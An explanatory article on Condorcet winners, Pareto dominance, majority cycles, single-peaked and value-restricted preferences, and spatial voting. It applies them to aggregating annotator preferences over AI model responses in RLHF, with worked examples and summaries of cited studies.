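# Condorcet winners and the choice of a single response by majority preference

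## What is a Condorcet winner, and how does it differ from an option everyone prefers?

A Condorcet winner is an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. It is named after Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician, and belongs to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into a group decision. The idea developed around elections and committees, but it applies wherever several people rank the same things. A recent example is the training of AI language models, where developers gather many people's judgements about how a model should reply and have to turn them into one way of replying, even when the people disagree.

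With only two options, the natural choice is the one that more people prefer. With three or more, "the option the majority prefers" becomes ambiguous, and under some of its meanings there may be no such option.

### Voters, rankings and majorities

A voter is a person whose preferences count, and an option is anything the group could choose. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* requires a ranking to place any two options in some order, to place no option above itself, and to be transitive, meaning that a voter who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The list of every voter's ranking is called a profile.

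A profile shows how many voters prefer x to y and how many prefer y to x, for any two options x and y. If the first number is larger, x beats y, and the difference between the two numbers is the margin. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. Strength of feeling does not affect the count, so a voter who slightly prefers x to y counts as much as one who cannot stand y.

The same encyclopedia entry has an example with 21 voters and four options that is worth going through slowly.

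| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Option A has the most first places, eight, but the other 13 voters all put it last, so it loses to each of its rivals by 13 to 8. Option C has only six first places, but it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. The definition depends only on which option wins each pairing, so a one-vote margin over B is enough. Whether it should be enough is a separate question, and Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, who wanted to count the size of each victory as well, would have chosen B.

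### From ballots to a model's responses

The usual way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model is trained on these choices to give any response a single score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly.

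In voting terms, each prompt is an election, the candidate responses are the options, and the annotators are the voters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, work with the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another on a given prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define a "Condorcet winning response" as one for which this probability is above one half against every other response. This is the definition above, with probabilities in place of head counts.

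The options in the election can also be defined differently. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider treating every possible response as an option, or every probability distribution over responses. They also consider every possible setting of a model's parameters, but think this hopeless to reason about. Most RLHF in practice uses a small explicit set of responses to one prompt. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) instead treat the prompt and response together as the option, because the reward model must eventually score any such pair. They grant that annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The single prompt is therefore the natural unit for asking what a majority prefers.

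The analogy with elections is imperfect. In an election, the list of candidates is short and fixed, and every voter can rank all of them. For a language model, as Dai and Fleisig point out, the possible responses are endless, each annotator sees only a few of them, and only a few annotators see each response. The annotators may also differ from the people who will use the model. So a response can be called the Condorcet winner only relative to a particular list of responses and a particular group of people. If x beats every other response on the list, it remains the Condorcet winner when some of the others are removed, but it can lose that status when responses are added, because a new one might beat it.

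### Two standards of dominance

One could ask for much more than a string of majority victories. Under the Pareto standard, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, x dominates y only if every voter prefers x to y. (A common weaker form lets some voters be indifferent, provided that nobody prefers y and at least one voter prefers x. When all rankings are strict the two forms coincide.)

An option is Pareto-dominant if it Pareto-dominates every other option. With strict rankings, this means every voter ranks it first, so one dissenter rules it out. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option Pareto-dominates it. This is a much weaker condition. If even one voter ranks x first, x is Pareto-optimal, because no other option is preferred to x by everyone.

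| Option | First places | Last places | Beats | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 13 | nothing | yes |
| B | 7 | 0 | A, D | yes |
| C | 6 | 0 | A, B, D | yes |
| D | 0 | 8 | A | no |

No option is Pareto-dominant. Three of the four are Pareto-optimal, including A, which most of the group likes least. D is not, because all 21 voters prefer B to it. Pareto-optimality is a sensible minimum requirement for a choice, but it rules out few options.

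Full agreement on a pair of options quickly becomes rare as the group grows. If each voter's preference between two options were a fair coin toss, five voters would agree about one time in 16, and 21 voters about one time in a million. Real people agree more often than that. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used a dataset of 2,710 small elections, in each of which five people ranked four AI-written statements. They report a reward model's error rate on the unanimous pairs, on the remaining majority pairs, and on all pairs together. The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, and the weights imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. That is about four times the rate for coin tosses, but even in groups of five, it leaves about three quarters of the pairs with a majority preference that not everyone shared.

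### Three facts about Condorcet winners

The majority standard and the Pareto standard fit together neatly, and the proofs take a line or two each.

*There is at most one Condorcet winner.* If two different options x and y were both Condorcet winners, each would have to beat the other. But x beats y only if more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x, in which case y does not beat x.

A Pareto-dominant option is always the Condorcet winner. If every voter prefers x to every other option y, then more voters prefer x to y than y to x, so x beats each y. The same is true under the weaker form of Pareto dominance, where for each y at least one voter prefers x to y and none prefers y to x.

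*No option Pareto-dominates a Condorcet winner.* If y Pareto-dominated a Condorcet winner x, then y would beat x by the argument just given, which is impossible because x beats y.

Choosing the Condorcet winner therefore never overrides unanimous agreement, because there is no other option that everyone prefers to it. However, a Pareto-optimal option can be far from a Condorcet winner, as option A is Pareto-optimal but loses every contest.

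At most one option can beat all the others in pairwise comparisons, but several can win majority acceptance when people only say which options are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge model responses to 107 value-laden prompts, with three participants judging three responses to each prompt. On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out more than one Condorcet winner but not more than one acceptable response. These judgments are not enough to determine whether a prompt had a Condorcet winner, or which response it was, because a judge who accepts two responses has not said which is better.

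### Ties, and outright majorities

The definition so far requires x to beat every rival, but some authors also allow ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts an option as a Condorcet winner if it beats or ties with each of the others. This version is usually called weak, and the stricter one strict or strong.

Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, give a good reason to be careful with the weak version. Suppose there are two voters and two options, and one voter prefers x while the other prefers y. The vote is a tie, so both options are weak Condorcet winners. Both are also weak Condorcet losers, meaning options that lose to or tie with every rival. A rule that must always pick a weak winner and never a weak loser therefore has nothing to pick. The same problem arises in larger groups whenever half the voters hold one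 ranking and the other half hold its exact reverse, since every option is then both a weak winner and a weak loser. Barberà and Bossert suggest an intermediate definition, under which a winner must beat or tie with every rival and beat at least one.

When an odd number of voters give strict rankings, no two options can tie in a head-to-head vote, so the strict and weak definitions pick out the same option. This is the case for an annotation project that collects three or five strict rankings per prompt. Ties can occur if the project collects two or four, or lets annotators call two responses equally good. "Condorcet winner" without a qualifier is best read as the strict kind, because only the strict definition guarantees that there is at most one winner.

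A Condorcet winner is more often confused with an absolute majority winner, which is an option that more than half the voters rank first. An absolute majority winner is always a Condorcet winner, since those same voters prefer it to every rival. But an option can be a Condorcet winner without a majority of first places, as Option C is with six out of 21.

An absolute majority winner is preferred to every rival by the same block of more than half the voters. A Condorcet winner also needs a majority against each rival, but those majorities may consist of different people. C defeats A with the votes of the groups of seven and six, defeats B with the groups of five and six, and defeats D with the groups of three, five and six. Only the group of six supports C in all three contests. Dai and Fleisig describe a Condorcet winner as an option that stands above all the rest "for the majority of voters",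 which could describe either kind of winner.

With strict rankings, a Pareto-dominant option is an absolute majority winner, an absolute majority winner is a Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner is Pareto-optimal, but the converse of each claim is false.

### How majorities can go in a circle

A Pareto-optimal option always exists, because any voter's favourite will do. A Condorcet winner may not. Take nine voters and three options:

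| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

The groups of four and two prefer A to B, so A beats B by 6 to 3. The groups of four and three prefer B to C, so B beats C by 7 to 2. The groups of three and two prefer C to A, so C beats A by 5 to 4. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other. This is a Condorcet cycle, so the profile has no Condorcet winner, strict or weak.

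Each of the nine voters has a transitive ranking. The majority preferences can still form a cycle because a different majority produces each of the three results, and no voter belongs to all three majorities. A voter who did would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no transitive ranking allows. Majorities that change from one comparison to the next also let C win among the 21 voters with only six first places.

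A Condorcet winner can still exist when some of the options form a cycle. If we add a fourth option D to the nine-voter profile and every voter ranks it second, the rankings become A, D, B, C for four voters, B, D, C, A for three, and C, D, A, B for two. A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle, but D beats A by 5 to 4, B by 6 to 3 and C by 7 to 2, so D is the Condorcet winner even though no voter ranks it first.

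Liu and colleagues construct the same pattern with four model responses. Three of them form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and the fourth beats each of those three, with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, also found the pattern in voter surveys. Of the 253 national elections they examined, four had a cycle among the options below a Condorcet winner. Such a cycle doesn't affect the choice of a single option, only the ranking of the rest.

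Condorcet published the paradox in 1785, in his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. The medieval philosopher Ramon Llull had already proposed voting by pairwise majorities. According to *Truth and Probability*, Condorcet became a more ardent believer in democratic decisions after discovering the paradox. It then fell into obscurity for nearly 150 years, according to Barbaro and Kurella, although Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered some of Condorcet's insights in the nineteenth century. The Scottish economist Duncan Black revived the subject in 1948, as did the American economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. Black, like Condorcet and Borda, studied particular voting procedures and compared their properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*,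 Arrow instead started with the conditions a procedure ought to satisfy and asked which procedures satisfy them. He found that none do when there are three or more options.

### What each standard gives up

Majority rule and unanimity fail different parts of Arrow's requirement that the group's preference be an ordering, which means it must be complete (it ranks every pair, if only as a tie) and transitive. Arrow's other conditions are that the procedure accept any profile of voter preferences, respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair only by how voters rank that pair, and have no dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering. It fails that one because its rankings can be intransitive. A rule that ranks x above y only when everyone does also fails only on ordering, but it fails because it can leave pairs unranked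 when voters disagree.

Unanimous preferences can never form a cycle. If everyone prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone also prefers x to z, because each voter's preferences are transitive. But unanimity leaves most pairs unranked. Among the 21 voters it ranks only one pair out of six, B over D, and among the nine voters it ranks none.

Treating every disputed pair as a tie would make the group's ranking complete, but it would no longer be transitive. Among the 21 voters, D would tie with A and A would tie with B, yet every voter prefers B to D. The group would therefore rank D at least as high as A, and A at least as high as B, but not D at least as high as B.

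Unlike unanimity, majority rule picks a winner from every pair of options when there is an odd number of strict rankings, but the results can form a cycle. For someone who needs one response to a prompt, unanimity tends to leave too many candidates, while majority rule leaves exactly one, or none if the top options form a cycle. One compromise is to require more than a bare majority but less than unanimity before counting one option as defeating another. Another is to keep majority rule and, when no option beats all the others, fall back on the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group.

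## Which patterns of preference guarantee a Condorcet winner?

Transitive individual rankings do not guarantee a Condorcet winner, as the cycle among nine voters showed. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that if we specify a winner or a tie for every pair of options, some group of voters with transitive rankings will produce exactly those results under simple majority voting.

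The proof constructs two voters for each pair. To make x beat y, the first voter ranks x first, y second and the remaining options below them in any order. The second voter ranks the remaining options first, in the opposite order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y and disagree about every other pair, so together they give x a margin of two over y and do not change any other margin. Repeating this for each pair that should have a winner produces the whole pattern. For a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the construction uses six voters, two with the ranking A, B, C, two with B, C, A and two with C, A, B. Ten options form 45 pairs, so 90 voters are always enough, and later constructions need fewer.

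Any guarantee therefore requires a limit on which rankings people hold, and the limit is useful only if we have some reason to expect their rankings to stay within it.

### Options on a line

Duncan Black described the best-known limit of this kind, single-peakedness, in 1948. Suppose the options lie along a line, as tax rates or thermostat settings do. A voter's ranking is single-peaked on that line if the voter has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%, and who it would be surprising to find ranking 70% second and 40% third. Single-peakedness does not settle how a voter compares options on opposite sides of the favourite, so the same politician might prefer 10% to 40% or the reverse.

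A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Without a shared line, the condition would exclude nothing, because any ranking is single-peaked on some line, such as the one that lists the options in that voter's order of preference.

An equivalent test is often easier to apply. A profile is single-peaked exactly when, for any three options along the line, no voter ranks the middle one below both of the others. Only the two options at the ends of the line can therefore be anyone's last choice, so a profile in which three different options come last cannot be single-peaked.

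By the median voter theorem, if a profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. To prove this, we line up the voters by the position of their favourites and call the median voter's favourite c. The median voter and everyone to their right prefer c to any option left of c, because c is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and that option. These voters make up more than half of the group, so c beats every option to its left. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that c beats every option to its right.

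For example, suppose five annotators judge responses that differ only in length. Their ideal lengths are 100, 200, 400, 700 and 900 words, and there is one response of each length. Each annotator prefers whichever of two responses is closer to their ideal.

| Contest | Annotators who prefer 4 | Annotators who prefer the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 4, 7, 9 | 1, 2 | 3 to 2 |
| 4 against 2 | 4, 7, 9 | 1, 2 | 3 to 2 |
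| 4 against 7 | 1, 2, 4 | 7, 9 | 3 to 2 |
| 4 against 9 | 1, 2, 4 | 7, 9 | 3 to 2 |

The response of length 4 beats each rival, although only one annotator likes it best. Distances affect just two of the votes in the table. The annotator at 2 could instead prefer 4 to 1, and the annotator at 7 could prefer 4 to 9, with both rankings still single-peaked. These changes would increase the majorities for 4. The theorem depends only on the order of the lengths, not the distances between them.

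For the same reason, the winner is the median ideal, not the average, which is 4.6 here. If the annotator who wants 900 words wanted 9,000, the average would rise to 20.8 and the winner would still be 4. Elkind and colleagues point out that this also removes a motive to lie. An annotator who wants a response longer than the median cannot move the median by claiming to want an even longer one, and can only move it further from what they want by claiming to want a short one.

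If the response of length 4 is not available, the annotator who liked it best now likes the one of length 2 best. The favour lengths become 1, 2, 2, 7 and 9, and the response of length 2 is the Condorcet winner. Removing options never destroys single-peakedness, so a Condorcet winner is still guaranteed. We can therefore remove the winner, apply the theorem to the remaining options to find the runner-up, and repeat. This produces a complete and transitive majority ranking, which has no cycles.

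The majority ranking need not match any voter's ranking. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters who rank four options a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, b, a, d. All three rankings are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d, but the majority ranking is b, c, a, d, which no voter submitted. This happens because the median voter changes as options are removed.

With an even number of voters, only a weak Condorcet winner is guaranteed. If the annotator at 9 leaves, the remaining favourites are 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the vote between 2 and 4 is a two-two tie. Both are weak winners, and there is no strict one. In general, the weak winners are the two middle favourites and everything available between them.

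### Voters on a line

One can also order the voters instead of the options. A profile is single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line such that, for every pair of options, all those who prefer the first are at one end and all those who prefer the second are at the other. The point where the preference switches may differ from pair to pair. Economists use this condition in models of taxation. If voters stand in order of income and one of them prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everyone poorer should prefer it too, since they would gain more from redistribution.

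With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is the same as the middle voter's ranking. Suppose the middle voter prefers x to y. Opinion on this pair switches at most once from left to right, so everyone on at least one side of the middle voter also prefers x to y. Together with the middle voter, they form a majority. This holds for every pair, so the middle voter's first choice is the Condorcet winner.

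When preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, but the rest of that voter's ranking may not match the majority's. This is because voters are ordered by their favourites among the available options, and that order can change when options are removed. Single-crossing preferences keep the voters in the same order for every pair of options, so the median voter's ranking matches the majority's choice in every pair.

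The two conditions overlap, but neither implies the other. For example, suppose three annotators, ordered by expertise, rank a plain, a half-technical and a fully technical answer to a mathematical question.

| Annotator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Beginner | plain, half-technical, technical |
| Intermediate | technical, plain, half-technical |
| Expert | technical, half-technical, plain |

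The intermediate annotator ranks the half-technical answer last because it seems to combine the faults of the other two. Going from beginner to intermediate to expert, the preference between each pair of answers switches once. The beginner and the intermediate disagree on plain against technical and on half-technical against technical, and the intermediate and the expert disagree on plain against half-technical. The profile is therefore single-crossing, and the majority ranking is the same as the intermediate annotator's. The profile is not single-peaked on any line, because each answer is some annotator's last choice. Elkind and colleagues, who give the same pattern using letters, note that a single-crossing profile must also be single-peaked if every option is somebody's favourite. That result doesn't apply here because no annotator ranks the half-technical answer first.

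### A condition on every three options

Both conditions are special cases of value restriction, which does not involve a line. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, proposed it to generalise single-peakedness and several other conditions then in use. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three options contains one that no voter ranks best of the three, or that no voter ranks in the middle, or that no voter ranks worst. Different triples may satisfy the condition in different ways.

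In a single-peaked profile, the middle option of any triple is never worst. The "never best" form arises when people want to be far from something. If a town must choose a site along a road for a polluting factory, everyone may prefer the sites furthest from their own home, in which case the middle site of any three is nobody's first choice. The "never middle" form arises when everyone ranks the same two of the three options next to each other. Suppose two responses refuse a request, one curtly and one with an explanation, and a third complies. If every annotator ranks both refusals above the compliant response or both below it, the compliant response is never in the middle.

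Value restriction prevents cycles when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one voter, so someone prefers both A to B and B to C, and must rank the three A, B, C. By the same reasoning, someone ranks them B, C, A, and someone else C, A, B. Across these three rankings each option is once best, once middle and once worst, which violates value restriction. This also rules out longer cycles, because when there are no ties, any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves.

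The rankings of the 21 voters in the earlier example, where C was the Condorcet winner, satisfy value restriction but are neither single-peaked nor single-crossing. Among A, B and C, nobody ranks A in the middle. B is never worst among A, B and D or among B, C and D, and C is never worst among A, C and D. Value restriction depends only on which rankings are present, so changing the sizes of the four groups could change which option wins but could not create a cycle, as long as the total number of voters stayed odd.

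Whether value restriction is also necessary depends on what is being guaranteed. A particular profile can have a Condorcet winner without it. Of the nine voters who produced a cycle, four ranked the responses A > B > C, three ranked them B > C > A, and two ranked them C > A > B. If one of the three switches to A > B > C, A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 7 to 2, and A beats C by 5 to 4. A is then the Condorcet winner, even though all three rankings that produced the cycle are still present.

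If we know which rankings people might hold but not how many people hold each, value restriction is necessary to guarantee a transitive majority ranking. Without it, the possible rankings include three that put some triple in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Elkind and colleagues show that any odd number of voters from three upwards can then produce a cycle, with one voter holding one of these rankings and the others split evenly between the remaining two. With nine voters, for example, four could hold the first ranking, four the second and one the third. A then beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 8 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

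A set of rankings that fails value restriction can still guarantee a Condorcet winner, which is a weaker requirement than a transitive majority ranking. For example, when a fourth option D came second in all nine rankings, D won although A, B and C formed a cycle. Any odd number of voters who use only those three different rankings will have a Condorcet winner, however many voters hold each one. If more than half the voters share a ranking, that ranking's top option wins. Otherwise D beats A, B and C, because each of those is the favourite of only a minority.

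However, this guarantee depends on D being available. If D is removed, the cycle returns. For the guarantee to hold whichever options are removed, preferences must satisfy value restriction. This stronger condition is useful to someone who does not yet know which responses will be on the list, but someone choosing one response from a fixed list needs only a winner for that list.

### When voters are indifferent

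Annotators often see no difference between two responses. Sen's original theorem, as quoted in *Describing Sen's Transitivity Condition in Inequalities and Equations* (2022), allows for this but requires the number of "concerned" voters, those who are not indifferent between all three options, to be odd for every triple. The organiser of a vote cannot ensure that this holds for every triple at once.

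Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, dropped the proviso and distinguished two guarantees. The weaker is that every set of options contains at least one weak Condorcet winner, an option that no other in the set beats. The stronger is that the majority ranking, including ties, is transitive.

For strict rankings, value restriction is necessary and sufficient for the weaker guarantee, whether the number of voters is odd or even. If voters may be indifferent between options, each triple must satisfy value restriction, limited agreement or extremal restriction, and different triples may satisfy different conditions. Limited agreement means that the triple contains two options, x and y, such that every voter considers x at least as good as y. Extremal restriction means that if any voter ranks x above y above z, then every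 voter who prefers z to x must rank z above y above x.

*Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) restates the theorem that the stronger guarantee requires extremal restriction in every triple. Value restriction is not enough, because ties can break transitivity without creating a cycle. Suppose two voters rank the options b, a, c and two rank them c, b, a. Then a ties with c, and c ties with b, but all four voters prefer b to a. Both b and c are weak Condorcet winners, so a choice is still possible.

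Extremal restriction holds automatically if every annotator sorts responses into two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each class, because nobody then ranks three responses at three different levels. The margin of x over y is the number of people who accept x but not y minus the number who accept y but not x, which equals x's total acceptances minus y's. Majority comparison therefore ranks the responses by their number of acceptances, so it cannot produce a cycle. This works only if the annotators are indifferent within each class, which cannot be inferred from acceptance judgements alone.

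### How much disagreement these conditions allow

We can judge how demanding these conditions are by counting the rankings they allow. A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings from which any odd number of voters can choose without producing a majority cycle. Three options have six possible rankings, which form two groups of three. One group is ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other is ACB, CBA and BAC. Three voters produce a cycle if each holds a different ranking from the same group. A Condorcet domain must therefore leave out at least one ranking from each group, so it can contain at most four of the six.

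The maximum size of a Condorcet domain is hard to determine for larger numbers of options. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact maximum for up to eight options and the largest known sets for more than eight. The table compares these figures with the number of different rankings that a single-crossing or single-peaked profile can contain.

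| Options | All rankings | Single-crossing, at most | Single-peaked, at most | Largest Condorcet domain | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 32 | 45 | 6% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 22 | 64 | 100 | 2% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 128 | 224 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 46 | 512 | at least 1,104 | at least 0.03% |

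A 1978 conjecture held that these sets contain at most 2 to the power n − 1 rankings for n options, which is the number single-peakedness allows. A counterexample appeared in 1984, but another author, unaware of it, made the same conjecture in 1992. Peter Fishburn then found a systematic construction that gives the true maximum for four to seven options and 222 rankings for eight. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives*, used a supercomputer to prove that the maximum for eight is 224 and that only one set reaches it, apart from relabelling the options.

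The largest Condorcet domain that Karpov and colleagues found for 20 options has 3,155,366 rankings, about one in 770 billion of all possible rankings. Their results show that the maximum size for n options grows at least as fast as about 2.198 to the power n. An older theorem by Ran Raz limits the maximum to some fixed number to the power n, while the number of all rankings grows faster than any such power. So the share of rankings that a Condorcet domain can contain shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows.

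The largest sets are also lopsided. In the set of 224 rankings, only four of the eight options ever come first, so anyone whose favourite is one of the other four has a ranking outside the set. There are fewer single-peaked rankings, but any option can come first in one. According to Elkind and colleagues, the full set of rankings that are single-peaked on a given line is the only Condorcet domain with three natural features: every option comes first in some ranking, two of the rankings are exact opposites, and any ranking can be reached from any other by small steps within the set. This is one reason single-peakedness still gets attention, even though value restriction is more general.

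These counts show that a Condorcet winner cannot be guaranteed unless people's rankings have a great deal in common, but they do not measure how often cycles occur. Five annotators hold at most five different rankings, however many are possible, and violating value restriction takes at least three. Even when three annotators' rankings violate it on some triple, the other annotators' votes may prevent a cycle, as happened when the split changed from 4–3–2 to 5–2–2.

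### Partial order, and the effect of discussion

Large groups will almost never satisfy any of these conditions exactly, since a few voters with unusual rankings are enough to violate them. We can measure how close a profile comes by the largest share of voters whose rankings are single-peaked on one common line. With three options, this share is always at least two thirds. A ranking of three options is single-peaked on a line unless it places the line's middle option last. Some option is last for at most a third of the voters, so putting that option in the middle fits the rankings of at least two thirds of them. The lower bound is one third for four options and two fifteenths for five.

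A high share of single-peaked voters does not by itself guarantee a Condorcet winner. Suppose that of 101 voters, 50 rank the options A, B, C, another 50 rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. All but the last voter are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, but A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. This cycle occurs because the other 100 voters split evenly between A and B and between A and C, so the remaining voter decides both contests.

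A few dissenters from single-peakedness cannot change the Condorcet winner when majorities are clear. Suppose the single-peaked voters, counted alone, have a Condorcet winner whose narrowest margin is larger than the number of dissenters. Each dissenter can reduce a margin by at most one, so the winner stays the same however the dissenters rank the alternatives. For example, if 90 single-peaked voters prefer x to its closest rival by 51 to 39, ten dissenters can at most narrow the result to 51 to 49.

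List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the general tendency by simulating a million random profiles over three options. For groups of 101 voters, a Condorcet winner was more likely when the single-peaked share was larger. Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in their election surveys, and suggest that a few lines of political conflict may make voters' rankings orderly enough to prevent cycles.

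List and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether discussion makes rankings more orderly. Some theorists had hoped that discussion would lead people to agree. A more modest hope is that it leads them to agree on what they disagree about, which List calls meta-agreement. People discussing energy policy, for example, may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and that wind power is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. They may still want different things, but if they all see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, their rankings will be single-peaked on the line from coal to wind.

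Their evidence came from nine deliberative polls in Texas, Australia, Britain and New Haven, Connecticut. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in randomly assigned small groups, led by neutral moderators, and putting questions to panels of experts and policy makers. At the end, they answer the interview questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, and between 132 and 343 participants ranked three to five options on each.

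The single-peaked share rose by an average of 10 percentage points, from 51% to 61%. The size of the rise depended on how much attention the issue had already received:

| Issues | Number | Average change in single-peaked share |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention before the poll | 7 | +14.1 points |
| Moderate attention | 3 | +11.6 points |
| Much attention | 3 | −0.6 points |

The share of participants whose rankings fitted the best available line rose most on the question of whether the towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, from 68 of 132 before the weekend to 106 afterwards. The options ranged from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to a state requirement. On the heavily discussed question of whether Australia should become a republic, the share fell from 83% to 78%.

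List and colleagues also measured how concentrated the participants' first choices were. Concentration increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell on average, so the rise in single-peakedness was not a side effect of people coming to want the same thing. On the ten issues for which they could measure knowledge, the single-peaked share rose by 14.7 points among the participants who knew more at the end of the weekend and by 5.2 points among those who knew less. This is consistent with learning causing the change, though people who end up well informed may differ from the rest in other ways.

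Most of the comparisons are between rankings before and after discussion, so something other than the discussion might have caused the change. The New Haven poll allowed a better test, because half the participants, chosen at random, discussed revenue sharing first and the airport second, while the other half did the reverse (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues 2010, *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*). List and colleagues report that, on revenue sharing, most or all of the increase in single-peakedness in each half's rankings occurred while that half was discussing the issue. This is good evidence that the discussion itself caused the change, at least on this issue.

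The results are weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles, because all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before the weekend as well as after it, counting options that tie. One issue had a winner even when the best line fitted only 24% of the participants. The winner was different after the weekend on eight of the 13 issues.

Discussion also did not always reveal a line that fitted most people's rankings. In two of the Texas polls, participants ranked five goals for their electricity supply. Both lists included low cost and environmental quality, and one also included avoiding outages and meeting everyone's basic needs. These goals have no obvious order from one extreme to the other. The share of participants whose rankings fitted the best line rose in both polls, but only to 36% in one and 33% in the other.

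## What happens when options differ in several respects, or when more than a bare majority is required?

A single line cannot represent options that differ in several independent respects, as electricity supplies do in cost, cleanliness and reliability. Model responses often differ in several respects too. Annotators may disagree about both how long and how cautious a response should be, and their views on length need not predict their views on caution.

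The spatial model of voting treats each option as a point in a space with one dimension for each respect in which the options differ. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, sets out the standard version, in which each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it in straight-line distance. In one dimension these preferences are single-peaked, so with an odd number of voters the median ideal point is the Condorcet winner. In two or more dimensions there is usually no Condorcet winner.

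Let (5, 4) stand for a response that scores 5 for length and 4 for caution. Ana's ideal is (2, 2), Ben's is (8, 2) and Cleo's is (5, 8), so the three ideals form a triangle. Their average is (5, 4), which looks like a sensible compromise. The table shows how far three responses are from each ideal.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
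| (9, 4) | 7.3 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

Ana and Ben prefer (5, 2) to the compromise. Ben and Cleo prefer (9, 4) to (5, 2), and Ana and Cleo prefer the compromise to (9, 4). The three responses therefore form a Condorcet cycle.

Every other response also loses to some alternative. For any point, at least one of the three lines through pairs of ideals misses it, because no point is on all three lines. Moving the point to the nearest place on that line brings it closer to both ideals on the line, by Pythagoras's theorem, so two of the three annotators prefer the new response.

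On a line, an option can move in only two directions, and at most one of them can attract a majority. In a plane, Ana and Ben can favor moving a response in one direction while Ben and Cleo favor another. The response (5, 2) has the median length and the median caution, so no majority would favor changing only its length or only its caution. It loses to (9, 4) because that response differs in both.

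Whether a Condorcet winner exists depends on how people weigh the two respects together. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, also considers voters who add up the differences between an option and their favorite in each dimension. These voters dislike excess length equally however cautious the response is. If there are two dimensions and an odd number of such voters, the option with the median value in each dimension is the Condorcet winner, which here would be (5, 2). With three or more dimensions, there may be no winner even for these voters.

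### The symmetry a winner needs

When people prefer options closer to their ideals in straight-line distance, a Condorcet winner must be what Osborne calls a "median in every direction". This means that every line through it has at least half the ideals on each side, counting those on the line for both sides. If some line has more than half the ideals strictly on one side, a majority prefers an option a small step straight towards that side.

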